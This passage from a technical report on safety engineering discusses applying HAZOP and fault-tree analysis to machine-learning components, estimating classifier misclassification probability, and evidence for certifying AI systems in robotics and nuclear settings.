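of the events, compared with 48% for four professionals without guide words. The real figures would probably be lower, because some events are obvious to everyone and others to almost nobody. Even so, adding people appears to improve coverage much more than adding guide words does. It also supports the HAZOP practice of working in a team, although discussion could either prompt new ideas or lead everyone to follow the leader.

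In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that differences between analysts' fault trees are legitimate. Arguing from experience rather than measurement, Siddique says that five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system, because they divide it up differently and have seen different failures.

Differences between teams can also help to estimate what everyone has missed. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If one team finds n₁ hazards, another finds n₂, and m hazards appear on both lists, the estimated total is

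N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

If two teams find 40 and 30 hazards, with 20 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Two teams using the same guide words may miss the same hazards, which would increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. Comparing a HAZOP team with an STPA team would be safer, although both might still overlook the same unfamiliar hazard.

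### Language models as analysts

Language models could make a second list easier to produce, but they may also make analysts' lists more alike. Siddique summarises several tests of the models' output. In one, four leading models carried out HAZOP tasks, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they produced made sense. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated for an STPA. Current models are much more capable, so these percentages are probably out of date. They also measure only how much of the output was valid, not how many of the real hazards it covered.

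Siddique is more concerned about how the model's list affects the people who read it. They may adopt its way of dividing up the system, spend most of their effort (an estimated 60% to 70%) checking its entries, and doubt any hazard it left out. Managers may also allow less time for the review. Siddique calls the combined effect the "competence shadow". The theory draws on research into how people use automated advice, but Siddique does not test it on hazard analysts.

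An invented example shows why the order of work could matter. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 50% of the hazards, and a model finds 40%. If they work independently and then combine their lists, they find

1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 70%.

If the engineer reads the model's list first and, as a result, finds only 20% of the hazards the model missed, the total is 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.2) = 52%, hardly better than the engineer alone. One arrangement that Siddique recommends considering is therefore for people and the model to analyse the system separately before someone combines the results. Another is for the engineer to finish a first analysis and then ask the model to look for gaps.

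If every team starts from a list written by the same model, their results may look similar because of the model, whichever method they use. Any comparison of hazard methods now has to control for this.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would give one learning-enabled system to separate teams, some with guide words and some without, and check their predictions against failures that occurred in use. The small factory delivery vehicle that Chambers analysed would be a good subject, because a company may run many identical vehicles and record frequent minor incidents. The experiment could work like this:

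1. The organisers choose one version of the vehicle that has run for a year, and collect its failures and near misses. The teams see only the design documents and test results from before its release.
2. They assign teams at random to a HAZOP or to a structured discussion of the same nodes without guide words. Another group could use STPA. All the teams have the same number of hours and a similar mix of skills.
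3. Every team follows the same safety standard, including any checks it requires on data and robustness. The results then show what guide words add to work that the developer has to do anyway.
4. Each team submits its hazards in a common format that states the condition, the error and the effect on the vehicle. "Misclassification" alone does not count, because it would match almost any failure of perception.
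5. Judges who do not know which method a team used compare its list with the failures.

Each team's score is the share of failures it predicted, with more weight for serious ones:

score = Σ(wᵢ × xᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ

Here wᵢ is the severity of failure i, and xᵢ is 1 if the team predicted that failure and 0 if it did not. Suppose 20 equally serious failures occurred. A team that listed 300 hazards and predicted six of the failures would score 0.3, while a team that listed only 80 hazards but predicted nine of the failures would score 0.45. The judges would also record failures that only the guide-word teams predicted, because these would be the most direct evidence of whether guide words find hazards that other methods miss.

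Using past records avoids two problems with the more natural experiment, which is to study a new vehicle and wait for failures. If the developer saw the teams' lists of hazards, it would fix those hazards, and the most accurate predictions would never come true. If the organisers hid the lists, they might leave people exposed to a danger that somebody had already identified. Past records are suitable only if the teams have not heard about the incidents.

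The number of people required may explain why nobody has done this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly 16 ÷ d² participants in each group, where d is the size of the difference in standard deviations. For the professionals in the Polish experiments, d was 0.5, which would require 64 participants in each group, or 512 people in total if each participant is a four-person team. For the students, d was 0.96, so 18 teams in each group would be enough, or 144 people. These figures are only a guide, because the Polish researchers tested individuals, and results may vary less between teams than between individuals.

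In a cheaper version, every team could act as its own control by analysing half the vehicle without guide words and then the other half with them. The order of the halves would vary between teams. But the guide words would always come second, because teams could not unlearn them, so the researchers could not fully separate the effect of the guide words from that of practice.

A year of records would also contain few rare, severe failures, so a team that predicted one might get no credit. Engineers could partly correct for this by trying to reproduce, in simulation or on a test track, the predictions that matched no recorded failure. If a vehicle did mistake a reflective floor for open space, the judges could count the hazard even though it had not yet caused a crash.

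## Whether HAZOP findings can support certification

A HAZOP finding can support certification if the developer turns it into a requirement and then shows that the system meets it. For a learned component, this usually means setting a maximum error rate and testing whether the component stays within it. Dong and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to connect these steps, using an underwater robot from the same research project as HILLS. Their method needs probabilities that a HAZOP does not provide. Public examples of an assessor accepting a guide-word analysis of an ML component are also hard to find.

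### From a worksheet row to a fault tree

The robot follows a route, inspects equipment such as pipelines and power cables, and parks in a docking cage. Dong and colleagues began by listing what a successful mission requires. The robot must inspect every asset, avoid collisions, keep a minimum distance from the assets it recognises, and dock safely. They then used a HAZOP to look for departures from these properties. Here is one row, turned on its side:

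| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Flow from object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning |
| Attribute | Data value |
| Deviation | Wrong value |
| Cause | Misclassification |
| Consequences | Erratic navigation; unsafe distance to assets; collision; failed inspection |
| Mitigations | Acoustic guidance; minimum classifier reliability for critical objects; maximum safe distance when uncertain |

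Engineers cannot copy this row straight into a fault tree, because a deviation can have several causes and several consequences. The researchers therefore take one cause and one consequence and write down the events that connect them. Their published chain has three events between the misclassification of an asset and the loss of a safe distance. Given how the robot's software works, such a chain could run as follows:

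1. The detector classifies a pipe as a floating ball.
2. The software does not register the pipe as an asset to protect.
3. The planner chooses a route that passes too close to the pipe.
4. The control software steers the robot along that route.
5. The robot is no longer at a safe distance.

The chain becomes one path in a fault tree whose top event is the loss of a safe distance. Engineers can work up the tree to calculate the probability of the top event, or start with a tolerable probability for that event and work down to set a limit for each basic event, including misclassification. If the classifier cannot meet its limit, they retrain it or change another part of the robot.

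When a mitigation introduces a new property that the robot must have, the HAZOP team repeats the analysis with that property included. This partly answers the objection that teams have little reason to question the safeguards they propose.

### How strict the limit would be

The following figures are invented. Suppose that a demand is one encounter with an asset, and that an accident may occur on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, or 0.0001. Causes other than misclassification use up 0.00004 of this, which leaves 0.00006. A misclassification causes an accident only if a backup also fails, so

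classifier's error rate × chance that the backup fails when the classifier errs ≤ 0.00006.

If the backup fails on 1% of demands, independently of the classifier, the classifier can err on at most 0.6% of demands. If the backup instead fails in 10% of the cases where the classifier errs, that limit falls to 0.06%.

To check the limit, a tester could present the classifier with n independent encounters and require it to get all of them right. A classifier with an error rate of p would pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5% when p is at the limit, which gives

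n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p).

| Backup | Chance it fails when the classifier errs | Highest permitted error rate | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the classifier | 1% | 0.6% | About 500 |
| Tends to fail with the classifier | 10% | 0.06% | About 5,000 |
| None | 100% | 0.006% | About 50,000 |

A single error during testing would raise the first two figures to about 790 and 7,900.

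The HAZOP row lists two backups in the same cell, but they may differ greatly in independence. Acoustic guidance uses a different sensor from the camera, whereas the distance rule relies on the classifier's confidence. The choice of backup in the fault tree could therefore change the amount of testing tenfold, and the worksheet includes no guidance on which to choose.

The tests must also be separate encounters. YOLO can process up to 100 images a second, so 5,000 consecutive images could be 50 seconds of video showing one pipe. Dong and colleagues avoid this by counting only the image in which an object first comes into view. If the robot meets 20 objects on each mission, 5,000 tests would take 250 missions. After retraining the classifier, the developer would have to start again and could not reuse any images from the training data.

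### Measuring the probability of misclassification

The error rate in this example is the probability of misclassification per input (pmi). Dong and colleagues define it as

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx.

Here x is a possible input, such as a camera image, and I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the operational profile, a probability density that describes how likely x is to be the next input in real use. The integral covers every possible input and gives more weight to the common ones.

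The weighting matters because a classifier's reliability depends on where people use it. Suppose a classifier errs on 0.1% of images in clear water and 4% in murky water. (These figures are also invented.) If 5% of the images are murky, the pmi is

(0.95 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 0.04) = 0.00295,

or about 0.3%. In a harbour where half the images are murky, it is about 2%. The pmi is seven times higher although nobody has changed the network.

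One way to estimate pmi is to count errors on a test set. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), which contains the first version of the method, notes that this requires many samples to support a claim of high reliability, and assumes that the test set represents real use. Both versions of the method also use robustness tests, which check whether small changes to an input cause errors. The newer one has four steps:

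1. Divide the possible inputs into small cells. Each cell is narrower than the estimated minimum distance between inputs of different classes, so everything in it should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how likely the next input is to fall into each cell, by fitting a smooth probability curve to data from the system's use.
3. Test many slightly different inputs within each cell and record the share that the classifier gets wrong.
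4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results: λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ. The uncertainty in the estimates gives an upper confidence limit.

This is practical for two-dimensional inputs, but each of the robot's images consists of 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers, which would produce far too many cells. The researchers therefore used a second network to compress each image to eight numbers and estimated the operational profile from the compressed images. They then ran robustness tests only around a random sample of known images.

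The experiments used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes). For each collection, one network was trained normally and another was trained on images altered to cause errors (adversarial training).

| Images and training | Error on ordinary test images | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 2.4% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.1% | 0.018% |
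| CIFAR-10, normal | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

Adversarial training reduced the estimated pmi for both datasets, even though it nearly doubled the ordinary test error on CIFAR-10. Dong and colleagues argue that reliability depends on both robustness and accuracy on new data, and that their estimate is more informative than either measure alone.

An assessor would still have to decide which number to put in the fault tree. For the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, the estimated pmi is almost four times the test error. The method assumes that all small changes within a cell are equally likely, but a real camera may rarely produce most of them, which would make the estimate too pessimistic.

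The MNIST estimate has the opposite problem, since it is about 50 times lower than the test error. The researchers attribute low estimates for MNIST to a very uneven operational profile. They also sampled 70,000 neighbourhoods from a set of 70,000 images, 60,000 of which the network had trained on. An assessor would probably want the estimate repeated on unseen images before accepting an error rate of one in 2,100.

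A further check used CORONET, a tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in people with cancer. The estimate agreed with the result of 100,000 random samples. This agreement supports the calculation but does not show that the assumed inputs match those hospitals will enter.

### When more robust training makes detection worse

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to the simulated underwater robot and to a real ground vehicle that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. The table gives average precision on test images. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a detector finds objects without false alarms.

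| Detector | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater robot, average for all objects | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Underwater robot, docking cage | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Ground vehicle, average for all signs | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Ground vehicle, one-way sign | 0.99 | 0.52 |

Adversarial training improved the underwater robot's estimated pmi despite the lower precision, but it reduced the ground vehicle's accuracy so much that the researchers warn of harm to overall reliability. Making the classifier more robust as a standard remedy for misclassification could therefore make the ground vehicle more dangerous.

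The averages also obscure the errors that matter most. In the underwater case, precision fell furthest for the docking cage, the one object the robot has to approach closely. The HAZOP can help because its worksheet requires a minimum reliability for critical objects, so the developer should estimate a separate pmi for the cage. The researchers also advise counting only misclassifications that affect safety. For example, mistaking an oil barrel for a gas canister may be harmless if the robot keeps the same distance from both.

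### What the calculation cannot settle

In the underwater robot case study, Dong and colleagues estimated the classifier's probability of misclassification per input (pmi) but could not say whether it was low enough. The fault tree can produce a limit for the classifier only after somebody decides how often the whole robot may have an accident. The researchers propose basing that target on the record of human divers or remote operators, as the aircraft industry did with historical accident rates, but they found too little data on either and urge manufacturers and operators to start collecting it.

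The fault tree also needs a probability for every other basic event, such as a thruster failure. A HAZOP identifies these events without estimating how often they occur. Equipment records may supply these probabilities for hardware, but a new learned component may have no records.

The calculation assigns zero probability to any hazard missing from the tree. In the invented example, suppose the team overlooked that the robot backs away when it is already partly inside the dock, and that this causes an accident on 0.0001 of demands. If the causes in the tree already add up to the limit of 0.0001, the true accident rate is 0.0002, but the calculations still show that the system meets the limit. More tests of the classifier would not help, because it makes no error in this scenario.

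Classification is also only one of the four functions that Dong and colleagues identify in object detection. They leave the safety arguments for the other three, locating the object, detecting it in time and tracking it afterwards, to future work. The perception guide words "late" and "intermittent" mostly concern timing and tracking, so a team could record a serious deviation under either word that the pmi does not cover. In the Tempe crash, a pmi based only on the first image of the pedestrian would not have reflected how the system's classification of her changed afterwards.

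### The Bayesian network in HILLS

The fault tree includes the classifier's errors but not their causes. Qi and colleagues sketched a Bayesian network to connect findings from the development process with those from inside the model. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows join uncertain events. Each event has a table that gives its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it.

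The example contains security threats, their causes, and mitigations. A threat may have one cause in the development process and another inside the model, and one mitigation may address two causes.

An invented example shows how such a network can help. Suppose a detector raises an alarm whenever somebody has tampered with the training images, at the supplier or in the developer's own storage. Assume that tampering has a 10% probability at each location and that the two are independent. The probability of an alarm is then 19%. After an alarm, the probability that the storage is compromised is 0.10 ÷ 0.19, or about 53%. If investigators then confirm that the supplier's images were contaminated, that probability falls back to 10%, because the contamination at the supplier already explains the alarm.

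The result depends heavily on the initial figures. If the probability for the storage were 1% instead of 10%, the chance after an alarm would fall from 53% to 9%. Qi and colleagues state that the probabilities in their diagram are illustrative. Experts would have to supply real probabilities and agree on the structure of the network, and some higher-level concepts are hard to express as variables. The tables also grow quickly, since an event with five yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 32 combinations.

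Another reason these figures could not go into a fault tree is that Qi and colleagues suggest setting the probability of a threat to 100% where no arrow leads to it. The network can then help engineers reason about a threat they assume is present, but it cannot estimate how often that threat will occur. Qi and colleagues describe the practical use of such networks in HILLS as an open challenge.

Developers could replace some of the expert guesses with measurements. For example, they could check a sample of labels to find the share that are wrong, then train several networks with different amounts of label error and measure the pmi of each. This would give measured probabilities for the link between "wrong label" and "low prediction accuracy". It would be much harder to measure how often an attacker will contaminate the data.

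### Where a HAZOP fits in an assurance case

Dong and colleagues place the HAZOP near the top of their assurance case, whose main claim is that the robot is acceptably safe. They replace this vague claim with a more specific one, that the robot meets all its safety requirements. They must then argue that meeting those requirements would make the robot safe enough.

For that argument they reuse a template from Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*. The developer must argue three things about the requirements:

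- they are well defined, so that somebody can check them;
- they are complete, covering what the hazard analysis, standards and law demand;
- they are valid under an accepted principle for deciding how much risk is tolerable.

The HAZOP mainly supports the claim of completeness. Other evidence has to show that the robot meets the requirements. The fault tree supports how the developer divided the robot's safety target among its components, and the pmi estimate supports the claim about the classifier.

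An assessor can accept the HAZOP and still reject the assurance case. It is more dangerous if a precise pmi estimate makes a case look strong when the hazard list is poor, which could happen. An assessor would therefore need to examine the HAZOP record, including the deviations the team dismissed and the version of the network it analysed. Dong and colleagues warn that limited experience or data can leave any of these analyses inadequate, and they recommend using several kinds of evidence.

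Some HAZOP findings are much easier to certify than others. For example, a finding may call for a camera monitor that detects blank images, which engineers can build with conventional software. Findings about the classifier's accuracy need the longer chain through the fault tree and the pmi.

### The search for a precedent

A precedent would be a case in which an authority or independent assessor accepted a guide-word analysis of a trained component as part of the evidence for certification. Much certification material is confidential, so such a case may exist without being public. The US approval of Collins Aerospace's altitude-advice network does not clearly qualify, because Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention guide words in their account of it. Chambers's HAZOP-based method for industrial AI is only a proposal, so it does not qualify either.

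Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has discussed specific uses of machine learning with companies before they apply for approval. *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector*, from World Nuclear News, reports that a first round in 2023 recommended a hazard analysis for each mode in which a company deploys an AI system. ONR says the safety consultancy Adelard produced parts of a mock safety case for that project. A mock case can show what evidence might look like, but it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a real plant may rely on it.

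ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) covers a second round of sandboxing. It concludes that companies can still use established risk assessment methods for systems with AI elements, and found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with existing regulation. This is encouraging for HAZOP, which is one of those methods. But ONR also warns that when a system's requirements are incomplete, a risk assessment has no clear reference point, which makes failures difficult to identify. HAZOP has the same difficulty when a team cannot state the intent of a learned component. The conclusions are not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application.

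Research commissioned by the regulator, ONR, is more cautious about dangerous uses. It consists of two reports, one of which is Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026). According to ONR's summary of the research, nobody has yet found a suitable way to assure safety where an AI failure would have significant consequences, although good system design may make assurance possible for some applications. Adelard adds that engineers cannot fully understand the risks by analysing algorithms in isolation from the people, data and organisation around them. That favours a HAZOP of the whole system over one that concentrates on the layers of a network.

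Other industries also lack an agreed way to connect safety requirements with ML measurements. The driverless-train project safe.trAIn (2025) points out that the standards contain no generally accepted method for showing that AI meets a safety integrity level. Fraunhofer IKS finds that machinery standards mostly apply the same requirements to AI as to conventional software and give little guidance on suitable safety measurements. A HAZOP team in either industry could identify a dangerous error and still not know what evidence an assessor would accept.

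Certification companies have begun to write their own criteria. TÜV AUSTRIA (2025) describes a scheme for machine learning that combines risk-based minimum requirements with statistical tests on independent data. A HAZOP could help a developer identify the risks behind those requirements, and the tests might produce a result such as a pmi estimate. A developer could therefore plausibly use both under the scheme, but its existence does not show that an assessor has accepted a HAZOP under it.

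One of the uses in ONR's second round would make a good first test. The proposed system examines X-ray images of welds and sorts them into "cleared" and "with defects". A second model then decides which defects need action. A radiographer checks every image with a defect that needs action, but only a sample of the cleared images. A team applying the guide word "no" to the detection of defects would soon see that the radiographer may never check an image whose defect the system missed.

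The companies' target is to detect 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence, which is the current industry standard. By the formula above, the system could meet this target by detecting 29 independent defects without a miss. Even 29 may be difficult to find, because good manufacturing produces few defects. A system that met the target could still miss one serious defect in ten. If it did, and the radiographer checked 5% of the cleared images (an invented figure) and recognised every defect in them, 9.5% of serious defects would still go undetected. The safety case would have to show that the plant's other protective measures could cope with them.
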